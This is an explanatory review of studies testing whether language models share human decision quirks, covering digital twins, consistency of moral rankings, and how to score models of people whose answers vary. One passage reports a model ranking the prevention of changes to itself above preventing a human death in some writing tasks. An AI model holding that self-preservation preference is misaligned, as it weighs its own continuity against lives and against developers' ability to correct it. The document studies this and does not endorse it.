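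Before each choice, the model read a cue that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. In one pair of cues, the buyer either had just earned a small reward or was making an ordinary purchase. In another, the buyer paid either with a gift card or from a bank account. Every model chose the premium version more often after a treat cue, and the average model did so more than twice as often. The reward cue raised the rate by 248% and the gift card cue by 36%.

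That matches the direction found in research on shoppers, but some of the cues are close to instructions. One practical cue describes replacing a product without overpaying, so a model that then picks the cheaper version is doing what the buyer asked. The gift card, which had the smallest effect, is a cleaner test because the buyer keeps any unspent balance either way.

The theory also predicts why the choice changes, and here the models mostly didn't fit. Suppose that after a practical cue, doubling the price of the fancy jam cuts its share from 50% to 27%, which lowers the log-odds by 1. A treat cue might simply add 1 to the log-odds at every price, so that the share falls from 73% to 50% when the price doubles. The buyer would choose the fancy jam more often but would be just as sensitive to its price. Under the theory, the treat cue should weaken the effect of price, so the share might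 fall only from 73% to 62%. (These numbers are invented.)

To tell these cases apart, Sun and colleagues varied the price and quality of the premium version in 132,000 further questions. They could analyse ten of the models, each with five kinds of cue, which gave 50 combinations. In 26% of these, a treat cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts. In 12% it had the opposite effect on both, and in 62% it matched the theory on only one. If the direction of each effect were random, both would match the theory 25% of the time, so 26% is a poor result for the theory. The models weren't choosing at random, though, since all ten consistently preferred lower prices and higher quality.

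Sun and colleagues conclude that models decide by a different mechanism from people. That conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, because no human participants answered the same questions. If the theory is wrong about how people shop, a model that violates it may still resemble them.

The models did show some signs of sorting purchases into kinds. When eight earlier examples in the prompt were all treats instead of all practical purchases, the premium share rose from 49% to 74%, even though none of the examples included a choice. Cues also had more effect on ambiguous products than on clearly practical ones, like dish soap, or clear treats, like watercolour paints.

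### Why larger models and more reasoning don't help

If context effects in language models come from limited attention, as the theory suggests they do in people, more capable models should be less affected. The evidence is mixed. Among the Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive to the cues than the two smallest. But the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, and both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive than the largest Qwen 3 model.

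Reasoning before answering didn't reduce the effect on choices in any of the four Qwen 3 models, and it significantly increased the effect in two. When the cue explicitly told the models to focus on the experience or on the practical trade-offs, all four changed their sensitivity to price and quality as the theory predicts, but only with reasoning switched on. For the other cues, reasoning had inconsistent results.

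Sun and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions and infer what users want may work against any gain in consistency. A better model might infer that someone buying a treat probably wants the nicer jam. If so, sensitivity to context is partly a skill and need not disappear in larger models. The study can't test this explanation directly. Its commercial models date from 2026, but its comparisons of size and reasoning use open models from 2025.

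### Decoys and digital twins

None of these cues changes which other options are available, so the experiment doesn't test the attraction or compromise effect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested both effects as part of 19 studies comparing people with their digital twins, with 1,784 participants in total. A digital twin is a language model given one person's answers to over 500 questions and used to predict how that person would answer new ones. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

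People showed the attraction effect but their twins didn't, and neither group showed the compromise effect. Peng and colleagues list the twins' failure to show either effect as evidence that twins are too rational, but the twins differed from the people they were imitating only on the attraction effect.

The twins were also too rational, or at least too well informed, in other studies. They showed much more knowledge of hidden fees and how recommendation algorithms work than their human counterparts did, even though they were prompted to allow for human limitations and biases.

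### The right average and the wrong people

Even if the twins had shown an attraction effect of exactly the right size, they might have been poor models of individuals. Suppose that adding a decoy makes 20 people out of 100 switch to flat A, and a model also predicts 20 switches, so it gets the average effect exactly right. If the model picks its 20 people at random, only about four of them will really switch. It will misclassify about 32 people: 16 who were predicted to switch but don't, and 16 who switch but weren't predicted to. A model that predicted no attraction effect would misclassify only 20.

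An experiment that shows each person only one version of the choice can't reveal this problem, because researchers can't see who would have switched. They would have to show the same people both versions, and repeat each one to separate the decoy's effect from people's ordinary inconsistency.

Peng and colleagues couldn't identify individual switches either, but they could compare each person's answers with their twin's, using two measures over 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who score high on a question tend to have twins who also score high.

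| What the answers were based on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts about the person | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model's 75% accuracy is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers achieve. Giving the model hundreds of personal answers barely improved its accuracy over using demographic facts alone. The correlation rose, but only to 0.197, which is still low.

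The two measures can give different results because a twin may rank people correctly but get their answers wrong. Suppose one person reports a lack of control of 2 out of 7 and another reports 4. A model given only their similar demographics might predict 3 for both. A model given more information might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, but only the second correctly identifies which person feels less in control.

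The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the person it was meant to represent. Twins that stay close to a generic answer can match a group's average while failing to reproduce the answers of people at either end of the scale.

Some of the error is unavoidable, because people don't always repeat their own answers. In an earlier test on the same panel, twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of people's accuracy in reproducing their own earlier answers. That test didn't compare the twins with a model given only demographic facts, so it couldn't show how much the personal answers had helped.

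Peng and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. All of these models date from 2025, so the figures may understate what a current model could do with the same personal data.

### Centaur and the difference between prediction and process

Researchers can train a model on human choices instead of describing a person to a general-purpose model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) presented Centaur, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. People in such experiments show many quirks, so a model that predicts their choices well has to reproduce at least some of them.

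Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their twins, using a short summary of each person because longer prompts made it perform worse. It was more accurate than the original Llama model, so training on human choices helped, but it was less accurate than GPT-4.1, which had no such training. Giving Centaur information about the person improved its correlation with individual answers, as it did for Llama.

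The twin studies were a hard test for Centaur because it had to answer many questions at once, often on unfamiliar subjects, after learning to answer one at a time. It also hadn't been trained to use a description of a person. The weak result is evidence against using Centaur as a ready-made digital twin, but it is much weaker evidence about how well Centaur predicts the kind of experiment it was trained on.

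Another criticism, which applies even when a model's predictions are excellent, is that fine-tuning rewards correct predictions however the model reaches them. A model trained on many decoy experiments could learn to compare the options in a way that makes A look better beside something worse. It could instead learn to recognise the layout of a decoy experiment and predict more choices of A. Both models would fit the training data, but the second would probably fail when a decoy appeared in an ordinary conversation.

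Sun and colleagues cite Centaur as progress in predicting behaviour, but warn that agreement between human and model choices doesn't by itself establish a shared mechanism. In their own study, the models looked human when judged only by how often they chose the premium jam, but differed from people when the price changed. They think settling whether the mechanism is shared will probably require intervening on a model's internal representations to see which ones change its choices.

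For some purposes the mechanism doesn't matter. A retailer forecasting jam sales in a familiar setting needs only good predictions. The mechanism matters more if the model has to predict what people will do after the setting changes, because two mechanisms that gave the same predictions on the old data may then give different ones.

### Testing for cycles when answers are random

Students did not always choose the same gamble from a pair, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. A language model's choices also vary, because it assigns a probability to each possible reply. Tversky's majority rule is only one way to test such probabilities for cycles.

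*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses three definitions. The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the language model follows at least half the time on every pair. The high certainty model raises that threshold to 90%. The general random utility model allows each answer to come from a different ranking, but every ranking must be transitive.

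With three options, a mixture of rankings has to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

and the same inequality with the options in any other order. This is the same limit that prevents a group of people with consistent rankings from producing a 70% cycle, which is the last row below. These invented examples show how the definitions differ:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
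| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | No | No | No |

The second row is a cycle of majorities, but someone who switches between consistent rankings could produce it. In the third row, no majority contradicts the ranking A, B, C. But anyone who always puts A above B and B above C should always put A above C, so no mixture of rankings fits.

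Wasson and colleagues asked five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast) to compare violations of seven moral principles, including physical care, loyalty and fairness. Each question described two wrongs in a sentence each and asked which was worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six versions of every pair, from severe wrongs to mild ones, and presented each version in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 pairs per model. They asked for a one-token answer and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so they didn't need to repeat any question.

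Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking at the 50% threshold, eight fitted one at the 90% threshold and 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking at the 50% threshold and six at the 90% threshold. DeepSeek V3.2 had nine sets that fitted one at 50% but none at 90%, so its rankings were usually consistent but weak.

Far more sets formed a ranking (36 out of 60) than chance would produce, although Wasson and colleagues emphasise how unstable these rankings are. If a coin flip decided each preference, only about one set of seven options in 416 would form a ranking (7! ÷ 2²¹). The test is also strict, because one pair on the wrong side of 50% can make a whole set fail, even if the model is almost evenly split on that pair.

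Presentation order had a more worrying effect. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other. Human moral judgments also shift with the order of scenarios, but no people answered these questions, so the study doesn't show whether the models are more affected. Earlier research that allowed for random choice found that human moral judgments were transitive.

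Averaging made the models look much more consistent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the 50% test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, as most people did in an earlier study. But Gemini hadn't passed the mixture test on any individual set, and the averaged rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok didn't match those models' results from any single set.

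The paper calls this an aggregation artefact, which is only partly fair. If a model tends to favour whichever situation comes first, averaging over both orders removes that bias and may reveal a real leaning. Averaging over different wrongs is harder to justify, so it would help to average only the two orders within each set of wrongs and then test for a ranking.

The resemblance to human rankings may have a simpler explanation. People had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than the examples of disloyalty at every level of severity. A model that judged each wrong only by how bad it was, without considering moral principles, could produce the same order at both ends of the ranking.

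The models answered without reasoning first, because their probabilities can't be read this way after they reason. The queries ran from January to April 2026. Newer models that reason before answering may be more consistent, or inconsistent in other ways.

### Preferences that change with the task

A model might rank options consistently within one task but differently across tasks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no task specified. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

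In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. Changing the writing task significantly changed the choices in 37% of 300 comparisons between tasks. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37%. Paraphrasing the question had a significant effect on that model in 10% of tests, and changing the temperature did in 5%, which is the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. Checks that only reword a question can therefore make a model's preferences look more stable than they are.

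The second experiment tested a claim from earlier research that a model has a stable utility for each outcome. Trhlik and colleagues collected 122,500 choices per model between 50 outcomes, ranging from gaining a dollar to preventing a death or a nuclear war. The overall order hardly changed with the task (the average rank correlation was 0.96), partly because the list contains easy comparisons, such as curing Alzheimer's disease versus nuclear war.

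The rankings differ between settings when the comparisons are closer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other settings.

Exchange rates between outcomes also varied across the five settings. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure probably exaggerates the typical change, because sampling error alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. Between two settings, rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

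None of this shows a human framing effect. People also write differently for a teacher than for Reddit, but no human writers did the same tasks. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what such a post would say rather than changing its view. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Either way, a developer who tests a model's values with bare questions can't assume that the results will hold for writing tasks.

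In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for a different inconsistency, between the principles a model states and the choices it makes. They wrote 23 general questions and several concrete cases for each. The probability of following a given principle differed between the general questions and the concrete cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are well out of date, and the study had no human participants.

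Many of these differences aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it would make a car swerve to kill one pedestrian instead of five, but not to kill two instead of five. The paper counts the last answer as a deviation, but someone can accept killing one person to save five and reject killing two, since the stated principle covers only sacrificing one life.

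A more convincing example comes from GPT-4.1, which picked the more attractive person when asked to choose a partner as "Peter". When asked to choose as "Kate", with looks and income unchanged, it picked the person who earned more. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed. A model's explanation may therefore leave out what affected its choice, as a person's can.

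Gu and colleagues excluded the third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. It did take sides in concrete cases. Language models also rarely chose to flip a coin when asked which patient should receive a kidney, so they may be more willing to withhold judgment on general principles than on concrete cases.

### Quirks that differ from human ones

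Several of the digital-twin experiments show that a model can be as easily swayed as people and still predict their choices poorly. Two of them tested default effects, the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if one does nothing. Peng and colleagues found a default effect in people's choices about green energy but not in their choices about organ donation. The twins showed the reverse, with a strong effect for organ donation and none for green energy. A policymaker who relied on the twins would have been wrong about both, even though the people and the twins each showed one default effect.

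A model can also get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. In another experiment, 1,000 people and their twins wrote about a memory. People who wrote about a time when they lacked control felt 0.32 points less in control, on a seven-point scale, than people who wrote about a time when they had it. For the twins, the difference was 1.00 point. For memories of gratitude, the effect was 0.81 points in people and 1.33 in twins. But the twins responded less than people did when a survey asked them to consider the other side of an issue, so they aren't simply more suggestible.

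The cause of a quirk can also differ between people and their twins. In a well-known experiment, thinking about accuracy made people better at choosing which news headlines to share. Peng and colleagues repeated it with entertainment news instead of politics. Among 1,003 people, first rating the accuracy of two headlines widened the gap between their willingness to share true and false stories by only 0.05 points on a six-point scale, which wasn't significant. For the twins, the gap widened by 0.61 points, much as the published research would predict.

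The model probably reproduced the original experiment's result from descriptions in its training data. The same may be true of organ donation, the classic example of a default effect. Familiarity can't fully explain the results, because the attraction effect is also famous and the twins didn't show it. Still, a model that shows a well-known bias may be repeating published findings. A new task with new human participants is a better test, because its results can't be in the training data.

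## How to score a model of someone who gives two answers

The digital-twin studies measured how closely a model's answers matched a person's. This is a poor test when the person's own answers change, because it can score a model that ignores the variation above one that reproduces it. Suppose a surgeon judges the same two kidney patients, A and B, many times and picks A 80% of the time. A model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. A model that picks A at random 80% of the time reproduces her variation but matches her only 68% of the time, since both pick A in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both pick B in 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

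### Why accuracy rewards certainty

If the surgeon picks A with probability p and the model independently picks A with probability q, the model's expected accuracy is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

When p is above 0.5, accuracy rises with q, so the best strategy is always to predict A. Accuracy then equals p, and no model can do better without knowing what will sway her on a particular day. A model that predicts A with probability p scores p² + (1 − p)², which is lower unless she never changes her answer or picks each patient exactly half the time. Over many questions, the highest possible accuracy without that knowledge is the average of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger for each question.

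Measures of distance can reward the same kind of certainty. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults, using Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study. One task was to predict people's choices in five economic games played for real money. A smaller model, fine-tuned on other participants' choices, had the lowest average error, 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Simulations based on interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29.

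### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

A better test asks the model for a probability and scores that. A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Log loss, which reward models are trained to minimise, is one example. If the true probability of A is p and the model reports q, the expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Its derivative with respect to q is zero when q = p, and that is the minimum. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for A, 0 for B), is also proper. Its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². For the surgeon who picks A 80% of the time, the scores are:

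| Reported probability of A | Accuracy of the likelier answer | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 80% | 0.93 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is the same for the last three rows, but 80% gets the best score under both scoring rules. Its log loss is still 0.50, because nobody can predict her individual answers any better. The same loss would be poor for a model of a surgeon who always picks A.

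Researchers should score the probability the model gives each answer rather than a single sampled answer. If they can't read the probability directly, they can estimate it by running the model repeatedly. With 20 runs, sampling error adds only about 0.008 to the Brier score in this example. Log loss needs more care. An answer that never appears in the 20 runs would get an estimated probability of zero, so the loss would be infinite if the person chose it.

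Some work on disagreement between annotators already scores models in this way. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from such disagreement, used cross-entropy, a form of log loss, as its main measure. Resnick, Kong and colleagues argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) that when a question has no objective answer, researchers should score a model against each rater separately and average the scores, instead of using the majority vote. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model will match a randomly chosen rater, while using the majority vote can introduce bias.

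The same argument applies to one person's repeated answers. If the surgeon picks A in four sessions out of five and models are scored against her majority answer, a model that gives A a probability of 99% scores better than one that gives it 80%. If each of the five answers is scored separately, the 80% model scores better. The argument is weaker if there is a correct answer, as when a biopsy will show whether a patient has a tumour. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against the biopsy in that case.

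### One answer per person is not enough

Suppose 70% of surgeons pick A and 30% pick B. This could happen because each surgeon picks A 70% of the time, or because 70% always pick A and the rest always pick B. If the surgeons judge the case again, 58% will repeat their answer in the first population (0.7² + 0.3²) and 100% will in the second. A model that gives every surgeon a 70% chance of picking A has a log loss of 0.61 in both populations. No model can improve on that in the first population, but in the second, a model that identified which answer each surgeon always gives could reduce the loss to zero.

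Xu, Santosh and Plank propose *pluralism fidelity*, which compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's. The 70% model would score perfectly on it in both populations. The measure is fine for a model of the whole profession, but it doesn't test a model of one surgeon.

Many populations will lie between these extremes. If μ is the overall share of A answers, then

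agreement on repetition = μ² + (1 − μ)² + 2 × variance,

where the variance measures how much people differ in their individual probabilities of picking A. If 80% of the surgeons repeat their answer, the variance is 0.11. But this could mean that about half of them never change their answer while the rest each pick A 70% of the time. It could also mean that everyone wavers a little, with 70% of surgeons picking A 92% of the time and the others picking it 19% of the time. Separating these cases takes many more repetitions. Anonymous single answers also failed to identify types of annotator, and for the same reason.

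Evidence is mixed on how much of this variation is within individuals. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels for the relation between two sentences. In 83% of responses they chose only one, and the paper concludes that much of the variation lies between people. But an annotator who confidently chooses one label may choose a different one a month later.

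In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 50 contested items in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Two labels from the same person differed 25.8% of the time, and labels from two different people differed 33.3% of the time. If a person's two labels are independent given their views, more than three-quarters of the disagreement between people would also appear within one person. The sample is small and the items were chosen because annotators had disagreed about them, so that share may not hold elsewhere.

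Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to sort the items by how much people agreed with themselves and with each other. Items on which people agree with themselves but not with each other would be subjective, and items with low agreement of both kinds would be ambiguous or difficult. When researchers sorted the items by reading them, their categories had no significant relation to the agreement figures (p = 0.26). But the researchers barely agreed on the categories for some tasks, so this was a weak test.

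### How high a score can go

A *noise ceiling* is the best score a perfect model could get, given the variation in people's answers. Studies of digital twins often compare models with people's retest agreement instead. For *Twin-2K-500*, the dataset behind the twins, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 people repeat 88 questions after about two weeks. Participants saw the same version of each experiment both times, so changes in wording couldn't explain changes in their answers. Their two sets of answers matched with an average accuracy of 81.7%.

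Peng and colleagues define relative accuracy as a model's accuracy divided by people's retest accuracy. It can exceed 100%, so it isn't a percentage of the maximum possible accuracy. For example, the surgeon repeats her own answer 68% of the time, and a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time, so its relative accuracy is 118%.

Retest agreement doesn't determine the ceiling on a model's accuracy either. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers to two-option questions. If every question is equally unstable, the ceiling is 89%. If people always give the same answer to 60% of the questions and answer the rest at random, the ceiling is 80%.

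A relative score also needs a lower baseline. On the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans' attitudes, the best simulations by Park and colleagues that weren't trained on the target questions were 72.8% accurate, while people who retook the survey matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a relative accuracy of 92%, but always giving the sample's most common answer would score 75%. It is more informative to report that the simulations covered about two-thirds of the distance from that baseline to people's agreement with themselves.

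For ratings on a scale, researchers often estimate a ceiling on the correlation between a model's ratings and people's. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) gives this ceiling as roughly the square root of the product of the human ratings' reliability and the model's. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, even a perfect model would reach only about 0.85. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains that two common estimators for brain recordings assume every measurement combines a fixed signal with independent noise. This assumption fails if people remember their answers or learn between sessions.

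The assumption also treats all of a person's wavering as noise. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and real answers on items with ordered answers, which rises to 0.74 after correcting for unreliability. The corrected figure estimates how well the simulations track the stable part of people's views, but it can't show whether the simulations predict when someone will waver.

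Some ceilings also treat differences between people as noise. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tests models that make the same prediction for everyone. To estimate the ceiling, it predicts each participant's rankings from the group average, once with that participant's own answers included (the upper bound) and once without them (the lower bound). If 70% of people always give one answer and 30% always give the other, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can't exceed 70% accuracy, but a model that predicts each person's answer separately could reach 100%.

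### Wavering on the right questions

A model may change its answers as often as a person does, but on different questions. *Error consistency* measures this mismatch. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it to compare the mistakes that people and neural networks make on images. It uses Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement in the same way as the model stability score in the kidney surveys.

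If two observers are each right on 80% of images, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them by chance. If the observed figure is 84%, κ is 0.5.

Kappa can also measure how well a model predicts who will change their answer. In the earlier decoy example, the model that picked its 20 switchers at random classified 68 of the 100 people correctly, which is the chance level. Its κ is therefore 0, even though it predicted the average effect perfectly. If it had correctly identified 12 of the 20 people who switched, κ would be 0.5.

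Kappa still depends partly on how often the model predicts a switch and how often people actually switch. If the model predicted 40 switches when only 20 people switched, kappa couldn't exceed 0.55, even if all 20 were among the 40. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the original image results, attributing part of the low consistency between humans and models to their difference in accuracy.

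The human baseline must also come from the same kind of comparison as the model's score. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, reports an average agreement (κ) of 0.489 between two people, with pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. But it scored the models against the average of ten people, which may be easier to match than one inconsistent person.

### Memory, fatigue and temperature

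People who remember their first answer may simply repeat it. If the surgeon does so half the time and otherwise decides afresh, her retest agreement rises from 68% to 84%. A researcher who didn't allow for memory would conclude that she picks A 91% of the time. A longer gap between tests reduces this problem but gives her views more time to change. Abercrombie and colleagues chose a two-week gap partly because earlier studies had found that annotators' consistency fell as the gap grew.

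Fatigue has the opposite effect, since tired people answer more erratically. Learning can make answers more or less consistent, because people may settle on a rule or discover a consideration they had missed. Randomizing the question order keeps fatigue from affecting the same questions every time.

Language models don't get tired and can answer each question in a fresh chat, so comparing their consistency with a person's can mislead. Shvets also had language models label the Sumerian myths. The expert's labelling consistency was 0.17–0.29, and the models' was 0.50–0.85. Shvets attributes part of that gap to timing, since the expert's readings were five weeks to ten months apart and the models' runs were almost simultaneous.

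A model's sampling temperature can also affect how closely it seems to resemble a person. For a one-word answer, temperature divides the log-odds. A model that picks A 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2. A developer could therefore match someone's overall rate of changed answers by adjusting the temperature, even if the model couldn't predict which questions the person finds hard. To prevent this, researchers should set the temperature on one group of questions and test the model on another.

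Rerunning a model and rewording the question test different things. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) first checks whether a model's labels stay the same over three identical runs, then whether they stay the same when the task design changes.

### What a test has to specify

Researchers need to settle several things before they collect any answers:

- Whose judgment should the model predict? Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question, while an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study correlated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on the second measure just by learning which answers are popular.
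- Over what period? A model of the surgeon's current views shouldn't lose points for departing from what she thought two years ago.
- Under which wordings? If the hospital always uses the same form, predicting her answers on that form may be enough. An assistant that discusses cases with her needs a wider test.
- Which variation counts as signal? A slip of the mouse shouldn't count, but a considered change of mind should.
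- Should the model match her choices, her hesitation or her reasons? A model can predict her choice of A perfectly and still give a reason she would reject.

Existing methods differ in what they count as signal. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method that takes each annotator's stable opinion as the truth for that person. This method would treat the 20% of cases where the surgeon answered B as noise, whereas scoring each answer separately counts them all.

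Asking people to review their answers is a compromise. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged their own labels and explanations in a second round, as well as each other's. Removing the labels that annotators rejected as their own raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, and peer review raised it to 0.69. For a model of one person, self-review is the better filter, because colleagues might reject an unusual view that the person holds. The data should keep both of the surgeon's answers if she stands by them.

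### A small study

Suppose researchers want to predict individual people's choices and hesitation over one month. They recruit 150 members of the public for three sessions, two weeks apart. Toubia and colleagues kept 82% of their first-wave participants through all four waves, so about 120 people might finish.

| Questions | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
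| Different kidney pairs | 24 | – | – | Describe the person to the model |
| Repeated kidney pairs | 8 | 8 | 8 | Measure ordinary wavering |
| The same 8 pairs, reworded | – | 8 | 8 | Measure the effect of wording |
| Pairs competing for an intensive-care bed | – | 8 | 8 | Test the model in a new context |

Participants can pick either patient or decline to choose. Those who decline say whether they consider the patients exactly equal, see strong reasons on both sides, need more information, or have no view. Those who pick a patient rate how hard the choice was, so that declining doesn't take longer than choosing.

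The model takes a person's 24 varied answers from session 1 as input and predicts their answers in session 3, giving a probability to each patient and to declining. Log loss can score hesitation and choice separately. If the model gives 50% to patient A, 20% to patient B and 30% to declining, and the person picks A, the loss is 0.69. Of this, 0.36 comes from the 70% chance it gave to the person choosing either patient, and 0.34 from the 71% chance it gave to A if the person chose one.

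The main baseline is the person's own answer from session 2, turned into a probability. If 80% of other participants' answers stayed the same between sessions, that answer gets 80%. Another baseline uses the share of other participants who gave each answer. These invented results show the log loss for choices alone:

| Prediction based on | Same wording | Reworded | Intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
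| Other participants' answers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Model without personal answers | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Model with 24 personal answers | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| The person's own session 2 answer | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

When the wording stays the same, the personal answers move the model 60% of the way from the group baseline to the person's retest. That falls to about 11% when the wording changes and to zero for intensive care. A model with these results would have learned how people respond to a particular form, but little about how they weigh patients' claims.

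A good model could also predict a person's answer better than the retest does, because one earlier answer is only a rough guide to someone who wavers. Resnick and colleagues measure a classifier's performance by the size of the smallest panel of human raters that outperforms it. Researchers could similarly test whether the model predicts as well as one of the person's earlier answers, or as well as two.

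To measure the effect of wording, researchers would compare answers to the original version in session 2 with answers to the reworded version in session 3, so that the time between answers is the same as for identical repeats. If 20% of answers change when the wording stays the same and 28% change when it differs, the new wording adds about 8 percentage points to the rate of change.

With 120 people and eight repeated pairs each, the margin of error on a retest agreement of 80% is about 2.5 points, or somewhat more because each person contributes several answers. For one participant it is about 28 points. The study could compare models but couldn't establish how stable any one person is. Measuring one surgeon's agreement with herself to within 10 points would take about 60 repeated pairs.

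## What a system should do when the reasons conflict

Even a perfect model of Ines could only predict that she will be torn between the two patients. A system that has to recommend one patient also needs a way to determine whether her hesitation means their claims are equal, and a rule for what to do if they aren't.

### An extra month of waiting

Ruth Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, describes a choice between working in a bank and being an artist, where neither job is better. The bank then offers another $500 a month. This improves the banking job, but it may still not be better than being an artist. If it isn't, the two jobs weren't equally good to begin with, because any improvement to one would then have made it the better job.

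The extra month of waiting that separates Marta from Ines is a small-improvement test of this kind. Patient B with that extra month, called B+, clearly has a stronger claim than B. If B's two extra years of waiting and A's three dependants gave them equal claims, B+ would also have a stronger claim than A. Ines still can't choose between B+ and A, so she can't consistently regard A and B as equal, and her preferences are incomplete.

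The test proves nothing if the improvement is too small to notice. An extra hour of waiting wouldn't sway Ines, but it might not sway someone with a complete ranking either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who has a single utility function but can tell options apart only if their utilities differ by more than some threshold. This person has no conflicting standards but seems undecided about close options, much like someone who follows the Min-δ model of indecision.

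Checking that the person notices the improvement doesn't rule out poor discernment. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the utilities are 5.0 for B, 5.8 for A and 6.2 for B+. The person can see that B+ beats B, but can't separate A from B or B+ from A. They respond just as Ines does, although one utility function describes them completely. An improvement worth more than twice the threshold would avoid this, because it would always make B+ noticeably better than A. If someone notices an extra week of waiting but remains undecided after an extra six months, poor discernment is an unlikely explanation, though still possible, since comparing a wait with a number of dependants may be harder than comparing two waits.

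### Parity and its rivals

If neither patient has the stronger claim and their claims aren't equal, some philosophers say that the claims are incomparable, meaning that no comparison holds between them. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that they can instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that hard choices are hard because of parity, not because of ignorance, incommensurable values or incomparable options.

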